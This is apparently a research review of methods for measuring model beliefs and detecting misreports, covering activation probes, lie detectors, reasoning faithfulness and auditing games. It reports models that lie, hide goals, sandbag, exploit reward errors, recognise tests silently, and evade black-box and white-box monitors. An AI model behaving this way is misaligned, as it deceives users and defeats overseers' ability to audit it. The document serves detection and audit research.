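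*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

A model that rarely mentions being tested may still recognise tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic as finding that this model did better than Opus 4.5 on a measure of how often a model says it suspects a test. But other analyses suggested that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so. A low rate of stated suspicion is therefore weak evidence that a model's test answers are typical of its answers in real use.

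But recognising a test doesn't have to change what a model says. Needham and colleagues measured whether models could recognise tests when asked, and a model that can may not consider whether it's being tested at other times. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that also measures how easily models can identify a given benchmark as a test. A researcher could use it to choose prompts that look more like real use, then check whether the model's answers differ between prompts that are easy and hard to recognise as tests. If they don't, evaluation awareness is less likely to explain the results.

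### What reasoning text adds

Reasoning text can reveal a misreport that the final answer hides. When asked about the user's gender, one model organism reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing, then answered that it had no information. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro transcripts and asked it to judge whether the tested model had lied. The transcripts included the reasoning but left out any system prompt with instructions to lie. GPT-5.5 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the model organisms, compared with 0.50 for the unrelated questions.

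That 0.82 is probably too high an estimate for other models. During training, Cooney and colleagues discarded examples whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief, which favours a judge that reads reasoning. They also didn't tell the models to hide anything from the judge, and they expect detection to become harder if models learn to control their written reasoning.

The user of a closed model often can't read this text at all, because the API omits, encrypts or summarises it. Two studies from 2026 measured how much the answer alone leaves out. They gave open-weight reasoning models questions with hints that pointed to a particular answer, then looked for any mention of the hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an even larger gap for three models:

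| Model | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint | Answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These figures are rough because they come from keyword searches. Leaving a hint out of an answer isn't necessarily a lie, since people also leave out much of what influenced them. But a user who sees only the answers would miss nearly all of the hints' influence on the three models.

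A summary gives the user only partial access to a model's reasoning. It could include the sentence in which the model decides to deny something, or omit it as a minor detail, and the user can't check the summary against the original.

Even the full reasoning text may be unfaithful, meaning it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites evidence from activations that some models settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that doesn't affect it. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. In *Lie to Me*, one automatic classifier judged the reasoning faithful 69.7% of the time and another 82.6%, and they disagreed most about hints that involved pleasing the user or staying consistent. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic's assessment of that model, arguing that a monitor that reads reasoning text will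 miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down.

Reasoning text is therefore more useful for exposing a misreport than for ruling one out. If a model reasons that the Nile is longer and that it should say otherwise, then answers that the Amazon is longer, the user has good evidence that its answer doesn't match its belief. If its reasoning also concludes that the Amazon is longer, the user learns less, because an honest model that believed this would write the same thing, and so might a model whose reasoning is unfaithful.

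## What activations add to the measurement

Someone with a model's weights can get evidence of a misreport that no transcript contains. If she suspects that a model believes the Nile is longer than the Amazon but says the opposite, she can run the question through the model, save its activations and look for a sign of what it represents as true. Two models that answer every prompt identically may still have different activations, so she may be able to tell them apart even though no transcript could. She still has to show that the sign she finds is a belief.

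### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, and researchers build one in four steps:

1. Collect several hundred short statements whose truth they know, about half of them false.
2. Run each statement through the model and save the hidden state at one layer, either for the last token or averaged over all the tokens. In Llama-3.3 70B, a hidden state is a list of 8,192 numbers.
3. Fit a classifier, often logistic regression, that predicts from the hidden state whether the statement is true.
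4. Test the classifier on topics it didn't train on, such as rivers if the training statements were about cities and animals.

For a hidden state *h*, logistic regression gives

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

where *w*·*h* means multiplying each number in *h* by its own weight and adding up the products. Suppose a tiny model has the hidden state (0.8, −0.3), and the fitted weights are (2, 1) with *b* = −0.5. The sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, so *p* is 0.69.

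The fourth step matters because a probe with 8,192 weights can nearly always separate a few hundred training statements perfectly, even if their labels are random. Only its accuracy on new statements shows whether it has learned anything general.

If the probe gives 0.69 for "The Amazon is longer than the Nile", that is its estimate of how likely the statement is to belong with the true ones in its training data. Every training label was either true or false, and none recorded a partly held belief. A researcher who wants to read 0.69 as the model's degree of belief would therefore have to check it against something else, such as the bets the model accepts.

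### Truth and belief

In their 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell trained early probes of this kind on statements about six topics, including cities, companies and animals. The earlier results on negated sentences showed that those probes had learned something narrower than truth.

Labelled statements also cause a problem that better training data can't fully solve, because the labels record what the researcher knows, not what the model believes. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant challenge for the whole approach. If a model wrongly believes that K2 is higher than Everest, a probe that reads the model's belief will be marked wrong on that statement, while a probe that reads something else might be marked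 right and score higher. Researchers can reduce the problem by training the probe only on statements that the model answers correctly when nothing pressures it to lie.

Burns and colleagues avoided labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method gives the probe a statement and its negation. If the probe assigns them probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, training tries to minimise

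(*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂))² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises low confidence, since a probe could otherwise satisfy the first by outputting 0.5 every time. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 receive a penalty of 0.25, while outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 receive a penalty of only 0.01.

Levinstein and Herrmann objected that a probe could pass this test by tracking popular opinion, which is also a weakness of coherence as a sign of belief. The second term also makes the method poor at measuring doubt, because if the model were evenly split about the rivers, training would penalise the probe for giving both answers equal probability.

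If the probe also works on new topics and negated sentences, some of these alternatives become less likely, but that can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Testing that requires changing the activations.

### Measuring which answer dominates

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues read and change the model's activations. They study questions with two competing answers. For example, a prompt might state that, according to an encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York, then ask for the capital. The model reasons for a few sentences before it answers.

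For each token of this reasoning, the researchers copy the hidden state at each layer into a separate run of the same model. The prompt in that run is "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the copied state replaces the one for "x". The model then continues as if "x" stood for whatever the copied state represents. The researchers try inserting each state at several layers, and the state scores 1 for Paris if any of the continuations mentions Paris and 0 otherwise.

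An answer's belief dominance is its average score over all *n* tokens and *L* layers:

BD = (1 / *nL*) Σ *ψ*,

where *ψ* is the score of one hidden state. Suppose the reasoning is 50 tokens long and the model has 80 layers, which gives 4,000 hidden states. If 600 of them produce "Paris" and 200 produce "New York", the dominance scores are 0.15 and 0.05, and Paris leads by 0.10.

In Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B, this lead changed systematically when the researchers altered the prompt, for example by attributing the false claim to a different source or telling the model whose knowledge to rely on. The lead also predicted the final answer. By amplifying the representation of one answer, the researchers steered the model to that answer with a success rate of 66.7% to 85.4%. This is fairly direct evidence that the model uses the representation. Use is the hardest of Herrmann and Levinstein's four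 conditions to test.

An API user can't reproduce this method because it requires copying an internal state from one run into another. The closest she can get is counting how often each answer appears in repeated samples. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues describe dominance as an internal analogue of that count.

Dominance isn't a degree of belief, though, because a model that reasons "New York is obviously wrong" also represents New York. Averaging over the whole text reduces the effect of such passing mentions but may not remove it. The rivers question would be hard because it names both candidates. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested similar sentences, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people or things, and describe them as substantially more challenging for their method.

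### How much access a lie detector needs

A probe can also learn to predict whether a reply is a lie, and one that does this well is useful even if nobody knows what it detects. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure how much access such a probe requires. They varied the access to the model, the number of queries and the size of the probe on three tasks that an auditor might face.

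In the first task, the auditor estimates a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. In the second, she tries to detect whether a developer has answered her query with the model's response to a different input. Both tasks use more than a thousand small classifiers trained on artificial data. The third task is to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

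For the fairness gap, seeing inside the classifier reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was large enough. This is expected because the gap is defined by the classifier's outputs.

Access mattered much more for manipulated answers. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries she made. Seeing the classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added another 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably retains details that later layers have lost, which would help her detect that the input was not the one she sent.

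An interpretationist would expect measuring belief to be like estimating the fairness gap, while a representationalist would expect it to be at least partly like detecting manipulated answers.

For the lie detection task, the researchers took about 450 simple statements per model, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", and 6 to 12 replies about each. A system prompt had told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The researchers then gave it a summary of the reply's log-probabilities, followed by hidden states from six depths, starting 97% of the way through the network. The table shows the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probe:

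| What the probe receives | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Averaged over different amounts of data, the probe's first hidden layer added 0.13 and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. But the first layer's advantage fell from 0.20 with 100 transcripts to 0.08 with 3,000. On Mistral, the smallest of the four models, more data fully made up for the lack of hidden layers.

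The size of the probe hardly mattered. Making it 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when data was plentiful, and plain logistic regression did about as well as the best neural network.

The most useful hidden state in Llama came from layer 78 of 80, close to the final activations that the old attack on log-probabilities could recover up to an unknown matrix. A linear probe can be trained without knowing that matrix, because its weights can compensate for it. An API that returned every logit might therefore give an outsider much of the same signal, though Goyal and colleagues didn't test this.

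The gap between text and activations may be smaller than it appears in the table. The probe received only a compressed count of the words in each reply, without their order. Also, every lie in this task was a wrong answer to a question that the model normally got right, so a reader with an encyclopedia could have caught nearly all of them without any access to the model. For example, when told to deceive, Llama wrote that Bishkek was a traditional Kyrgyz cuisine.

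The researchers hid the system prompt from the probe, but the prompt was still in the context of the model whose activations the probe read, so the probe may also have partly detected the instruction to lie. A model that misled a user without being told to would have no such instruction in its context.

The scores in the table are averages over 64 runs. Some of the paper's charts show only the best run, chosen by its score on the test data, so they are slightly too favourable. With text alone, for example, Gemma's average was 0.91 and its best run scored 0.93.

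### Other kinds of lie

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on kinds of lie that weren't in the training data. With full access and all the training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

The transcripts came from *Liars' Bench* (2025), a dataset by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues. In one part, a user announces a harmful purpose, such as a cyberattack, and asks a multiple-choice question, and the model lies by picking an option it doesn't believe is right. In another, the user asks only whether the model knows the answer, and the model lies by denying that it does. In the third, the model claims the opposite of its usual character, for instance saying it is selfish when it normally says it is supportive.

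| Kind of lie | Model | Text only | With log-probabilities | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a wrong option | Llama | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| | Mistral | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| | Qwen | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Denying knowledge | Llama | 0.54 | – | 0.56 |
| | Mistral | 0.41 | – | 0.68 |
| | Qwen | 0.63 | – | 0.87 |
| Reversing its character | Llama | 0.73 | – | 0.81 |
| | Gemma | 0.65 | – | 0.79 |

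Full access always beat text alone, but it did worse than log-probabilities when models picked wrong options. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the eight log-probability figures describe the model's output in general terms, while a hidden state contains so much detail that the probe can learn things specific to one kind of lie. With hidden layers available, increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the score on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028 on average.

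These results fit those of Kretschmar and colleagues, who found that existing detectors fail systematically on some kinds of lie, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. According to Cooney and colleagues, both the unrelated follow-up questions and a standard activation probe performed close to chance on many parts of the benchmark. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim found in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2026) that white-box probes only weakly outperformed black-box ones. The first hidden layer's large advantage therefore seems to depend on testing a probe on the same kind of lie it was trained on.

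Cooney and colleagues ran the most direct comparison on lies that training had instilled. Besides the unrelated questions, which use log-probabilities, they tested two activation probes. The Apollo probe, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), averages its score over the words of the reply. The Did-You-Lie probe, which Cooney and colleagues designed, asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its "yes" or "no". The table gives median AUROCs:

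| Detector | What it reads | Lies the prompt asked for | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | Log-probabilities | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo | Activations during the reply | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | Activations at the follow-up answer | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Access to activations gave no advantage in detecting lies that the prompt asked for. It did help with lies instilled by training, though neither probe worked well. The Apollo probe was even less useful in practice than its score of 0.75 suggests. A detector needs a threshold above which it calls a reply a lie, and the researchers set it so that about 1% of ordinary replies would exceed it. With that threshold, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The probe often scored lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold didn't fall between their scores.

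The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When a prompt alone told the original model to hide the user's gender, the Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused the probe's later decline. The Apollo probe did badly on that secret even without fine-tuning.

Published thresholds can be wrong too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

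### One log-probability against a large probe

More varied training data may solve some of these problems. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes on 152,980 of them. They aimed only to detect statements that the model believes are false, without judging whether it intends to deceive. In most of the training examples, the false statement contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation, so the same labels can be used for any competent model.

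Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers at every token of the last exchange. The researchers ask "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and use the difference between the probe's two scores.

They tested this on eight fine-tuned models that pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, seven of them made by Cooney and colleagues. In one comparison, two models deny the same goal, but only one has it. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same structure, so a reader can't tell which model is lying. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

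Across the eight models, the probe's median AUROC was 0.908, and it scored above 0.90 on five of them. This is clearly better than the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues reported, although the new test may have been easier. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a lie only if a monitor could recognise it from the model's reasoning, and an honest denial only if the monitor didn't flag it, which removes unclear cases.

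A much simpler method did just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913. It subtracts the log-probability of "Yes" from that of "No" after the same question, so the score is higher when the model is more inclined to admit a lie. It also matched the probe in a test where a hint pushed models to change their answers to exam questions. Both methods scored near the maximum on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, though the probe did better on some smaller models. So a user with log-probabilities could have done about as well on these models as one with access to their activations.

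Suppose a model is asked whether it lied, and the log-probability of the word that admits it minus that of the word that denies it is −7 after a lie and −9 after an honest denial. The model then says it lied in about 9 of 10,000 samples after the lie and about 1 of 10,000 after the honest denial. Log-probabilities show this gap in one call if the API lists both words, but a user who sees only text would need tens of thousands of samples to detect it.

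These models are therefore easier to detect than the earlier Model B, which also matches an honest model's log-probabilities. The experiments don't include a model like Model B.

Low scores on two of the eight models are hard to interpret. One of these models underperforms on maths questions and denies doing so, and the probe reached only 0.63 on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has this goal until it sees itself acting on it. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, the score rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, and a second tool for interpreting activations supported it. But the score could be equally low whether the probe missed a belief or the model lacked one, so explanations like this need evidence from outside the probe.

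The other model promotes a fictional cloud provider, but only when its system prompt identifies the user as a business customer. For those customers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with a false alarm rate of 2%. When the system prompt said the user was on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no such goal. A probe measures the model's state in one conversation, so researchers with access to activations still have to find the right prompts.

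### Whether an open model can stand in for a closed one

All these experiments used open-weight models. A user of GPT-6 Astra would like to know whether the results tell her anything about Astra.

She can't take a probe from one model and use it on another. A probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, and Mistral's hidden states have 5,120 numbers while Llama's have 8,192. Qwen's also have 8,192, but a number in the same position may not represent the same thing in Qwen as in Llama. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for every model, including each fine-tuned version. She also can't learn what Astra believes by running its replies through Llama and reading Llama's activations, because those would show how Llama processes the text.

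General findings are more likely to carry over, such as the finding that log-probabilities detect some lies as well as a probe does. A reasonable first check is whether the open and closed models behave alike on the same prompts. For example, in *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that plans and runs experiments on other models. It found that GPT, Gemini and Claude models confuse facts with other people's beliefs, and that open-weight models do too. After reading that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model may say that the final is there, although the same model otherwise correctly answers that it is in New Jersey.

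To find the cause, the system studied Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose developers released weights from many stages of training. It switched off a single attention head, one of several in a layer, in a Pythia model with one billion parameters. Accuracy on where James believes the final is fell from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on where it really is stayed at 0.71. Switching off a different group of heads cut accuracy on the real location from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on James's belief to 1.00.

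The shared mistakes make it more plausible that GPT and Claude have similar heads, but they don't establish it, because a much larger model could make the same mistakes for another reason. Wang and colleagues could trace the mechanism only in models whose weights they had, so their evidence for the closed models is purely behavioural.

The finding should also hold across different open models and not weaken as models become more capable. The evidence for this depends on the kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 models prompted to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. This is some reason to expect them to work on a capable closed model that is prompted to lie. For lies instilled by training, the team tested only two closely related Qwen models, too few to show a trend. Goyal and colleagues found large differences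 between models even on simple lies. With text alone and a smaller probe, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma. Goyal and colleagues warn that an access requirement set on one model may not suit another.

Training is harder to match because outsiders don't know how Astra's post-training compares with that of any open model. Fine-tuning alone weakened the Did-You-Lie probe on a model where it had worked before. If a closed model learned to misreport something, it may have learned to do so in a way that no published experiment has imitated.

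Cooney and colleagues report that Wang and others (2025) found that probes like Apollo performed poorly on a closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. One older model can't settle whether probes that work on open models will also work on closed ones, but the result is a reason not to assume they will.

Open models may be more useful to her for testing methods that she can then apply through an API. She could ask several open models about rivers and mountains, and compare their bets and stated probabilities with what probes read from their activations. If the answers and the probe readings agreed across several model families, and the closed model's answers followed the same pattern, she would have more reason to trust its answers. She would still be assuming that the closed model's activations agree with its answers, which only the provider, or someone the provider gives access to, can check.

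## Whether black-box access is enough for an audit

A provider that lets outsiders check a closed model's activations has to decide whom to admit and how much to show them. The same choice comes up in AI audits generally. An audit is a structured evaluation of how well a system meets requirements such as not discriminating against applicants or not deceiving users.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors can't audit a model rigorously if they can only send it inputs and read its outputs. At the time, all publicly known outside audits of leading closed models had been of this kind, sometimes with a little documentation added. They add that deeper access wouldn't guarantee a rigorous audit, and they want every audit to state what access the auditors had.

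Their argument rests on a survey of research up to early 2024. Researchers have since tested it more directly by planting a flaw in a model and seeing which tools help an auditor find it.

### The objections to black-box tests

Casper and colleagues first point out that there are too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off). They can prove that a failure exists by finding one input that causes it, but no finite number of queries can prove that there is no such input unless they make further assumptions.

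The limits of black-box access matter for measuring a belief mainly if the model might misreport it, because the user may never try the prompts that would expose the misreport.

Black-box auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately. For example, they can't tell whether a model refused a dangerous request or a filter blocked it. This is the same credit assignment problem that affects anyone trying to attribute a belief to the model rather than to the whole product. For safety testing, the whole system may be the right thing to test, since the public will use it with the filter on. But an auditor who has only seen the filtered system doesn't know what would happen if someone got past the filter.

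Another complaint is that black-box results can mislead because they depend on which inputs the auditor chose. A hiring model might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the flaw. Both problems affect belief measurement, since results vary with the wording of the questions and a developer could train a model to answer a well-known set of questions consistently.

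Explanations of a model's decisions are unreliable too. The model's own account often doesn't match how it made the decision, and methods that change the input to see how the output changes can misidentify the cause. This objection matters most when an auditor wants to know *why* a model believes a claim. To measure how strongly the model believes it, the auditor can compare the model's stated probabilities with its choices, without having to trust any explanation.

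Finally, Casper and colleagues say that black-box tests do little to help developers fix the problems they find. The main remedy is to train the model on the examples that went wrong, which may leave the underlying problem in place. They cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid nearly all of a model's safety training. This gives developers a good reason to want white-box audits, but it doesn't affect the measurement of a belief, since the user only wants to know what the model believes about the rivers, not to change it.

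### What deeper access allows

An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, instead of trying changes blindly. Auditors without gradients can get some of this benefit by building an attack on an open model and trying it on a closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

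An auditor with access to the model's internals can also attack the activations directly. If no small change to the activations makes the model misbehave, she has stronger assurance than testing prompts would give her, because she has covered internal states she might never have found a prompt for. If a model hides a belief, either kind of attack could help find the rare conditions in which the model acts on it.

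Interpretability tools are closer to what is required for this kind of measurement. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests can only show that it didn't do so in the conversations she tried. But if no classifier could predict from the activations whether the user had said he was conservative or liberal, the model would have no information to adapt to. It is hard to establish that no classifier could, because a probe may fail simply because it is a bad probe. This happens easily, as shown by existing lie detectors that scored close to chance on some kinds of lie.

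Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning can bring back abilities that a developer has trained a model not to show, which makes it a useful test for dangerous knowledge. But fine-tuning is an awkward way to measure a belief, because it changes the model. If a model says that the Nile is longer than the Amazon only after fine-tuning, the training may have revealed a belief the model already had or created a new one.

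Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and tested the system, including training data, code, documentation and internal evaluation results. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets, for instance, found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Such access could be very useful for detecting a misreport. An auditor who found thousands of training examples that taught a model to say the Amazon is longer, whatever the evidence, would have good reason to distrust its answer before running any tests.

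### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other people try to find it. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), the model pursued an objective of exploiting errors in how its training rewarded it, and had been trained to conceal this. Three of four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* summarises the result as showing that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team limited to API access failed.

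The game supports Casper and colleagues less strongly than it seems to, because it confounds access to weights (white-box) with access to training data (outside-the-box). We can't tell from it whether the API team would have succeeded with the data alone, and a developer might be much more willing to share one than the other. Also, only one team lacked deeper access. If access made no difference and exactly one of four equally skilled teams was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the API team.

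In a second game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had auditors look for models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. Here too, black-box access wasn't enough to identify the models, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Human auditors are hard to recruit and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method.

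The agent could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. The table gives some of the success rates:

| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
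| Text completion with generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. In each, a second language model generated a varied set of prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

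The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confession. On models with the tougher training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Steering towards honesty, which adds a direction associated with honest answers to the activations, made results worse throughout. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on them.

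A white-box tool helped the agent find that some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. For the version trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can often interpret, the agent saw features related to AI governance, asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 runs. With prefilling and generated prompts, it succeeded in 15.

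This evidence against Casper and colleagues is weaker for closed models, because the three best black-box tools all need control over the raw text that the model continues. One of them is prefilling, which Claude Opus 5 does not allow. The other two have the model write the next user message or continue text without any chat format, but a chat API normally adds that format. The 35.5% that the agent reached with chat alone is probably the better guide to what an outsider could achieve with a closed model.

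The results also depend on the agent. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it, and it often failed to work out what the interpretability tools had found. For example, one model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about code. A more capable auditor might learn more from either kind of access.

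The hardest models to audit were those that had learned from conversations and received the tougher training. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat. White-box access of the kind tested wouldn't have made a failing audit of these models succeed.

### When the model explains itself

An auditor who learns something from a white-box tool might have learned the same thing by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. To control for it, they trained 720 small models to use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. A third of the models explained their decisions truthfully, a third gave no explanation, and a third confidently described a different rule.

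An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest. Let *D* be those ten decisions, *V* the model's explanation and *W* the output of a white-box tool. For a new case *X* on which the model answers *Y*, Zhong and colleagues prove that the best possible accuracy satisfies

0 ≤ Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

Here *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much the auditor learns about the answer from *W* beyond what she already knows from the rest. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, *I* is 0 and no white-box tool can improve on it. A gain of five percentage points requires an *I* of at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. For comparison, learning the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely gives an *I* of 0.69.

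In the experiments, when the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools based on gradients improved accuracy by three to five percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and two other kinds of tool did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients show which facts the decision depends on, whereas the other tools mostly show which facts are in the prompt.

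White-box access therefore helped where Casper and colleagues would expect, with models whose self-reports were not useful. But the gain was small, even though the rules were simple and used at most four of the ten facts. The models had only two billion parameters, so the size of the gain may be different for a model like GPT-6 Astra.

Other studies from 2026 suggest that the ranking of the tools depends on the flaw. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in clinical models. All three white-box tools helped it find racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding age bias. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that put their bias into words (a rank correlation of 0.79). This is a problem for users of closed models if much of that text is in the hidden reasoning.

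*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that black-box audits missed a model's hidden loyalty unless the auditor knew in advance whom the model favoured. Casper and colleagues had predicted this failure because a model has too many possible inputs for an auditor to test them all.

All these games use flaws that researchers planted, usually by fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that the results can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether they apply to flaws that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted flaws may be easier to find because fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of the activations.

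### Audits that steer the activations

Bias is a good test of whether black-box access is enough because auditors have a standard black-box method for it. They change an applicant's gender or race in the prompt and see whether the decision changes. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) instead change how strongly the model's activations represent gender or race.

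They first find a direction *v* in the activations that separates, for example, feminine from masculine text. They then remove gender from the prompt and replace the activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − *ρv̂* + *λv*,

where *v̂* is *v* scaled to length 1. Subtracting *ρv̂* takes out whatever gender signal remains, and *λ* adds a chosen amount back, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The bias score is the slope of the model's output against *λ*. If the probability of a "bad credit" verdict fell steadily from 0.52 at −1 to 0.42 at 1, the slope would be −0.05, or −5 percentage points.

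They tried this on credit scoring with four open models of seven or eight billion parameters. A negative score in the table means the model was less likely to call women a bad risk than it was to call men one. The last column comes from a second black-box test, which left out the applicant's stated gender and used first names that are almost always given to only one sex.

| Model | Steering | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names |
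|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.1 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.4 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.7 | 1.1 | −1.8 |

Changing only the stated gender made Llama look almost unbiased. Steering gave a much higher bias score, and the test using names suggests that the higher score was more accurate. Cyberey and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence for white-box auditing, since steering revealed the bias without anyone having to guess which words would trigger it. But the names test is also black-box, and it recovered most of the effect on Llama. For Qwen, all three methods gave about the same result. White-box access was useful here mainly because it showed that the stated-gender test was a poor one.

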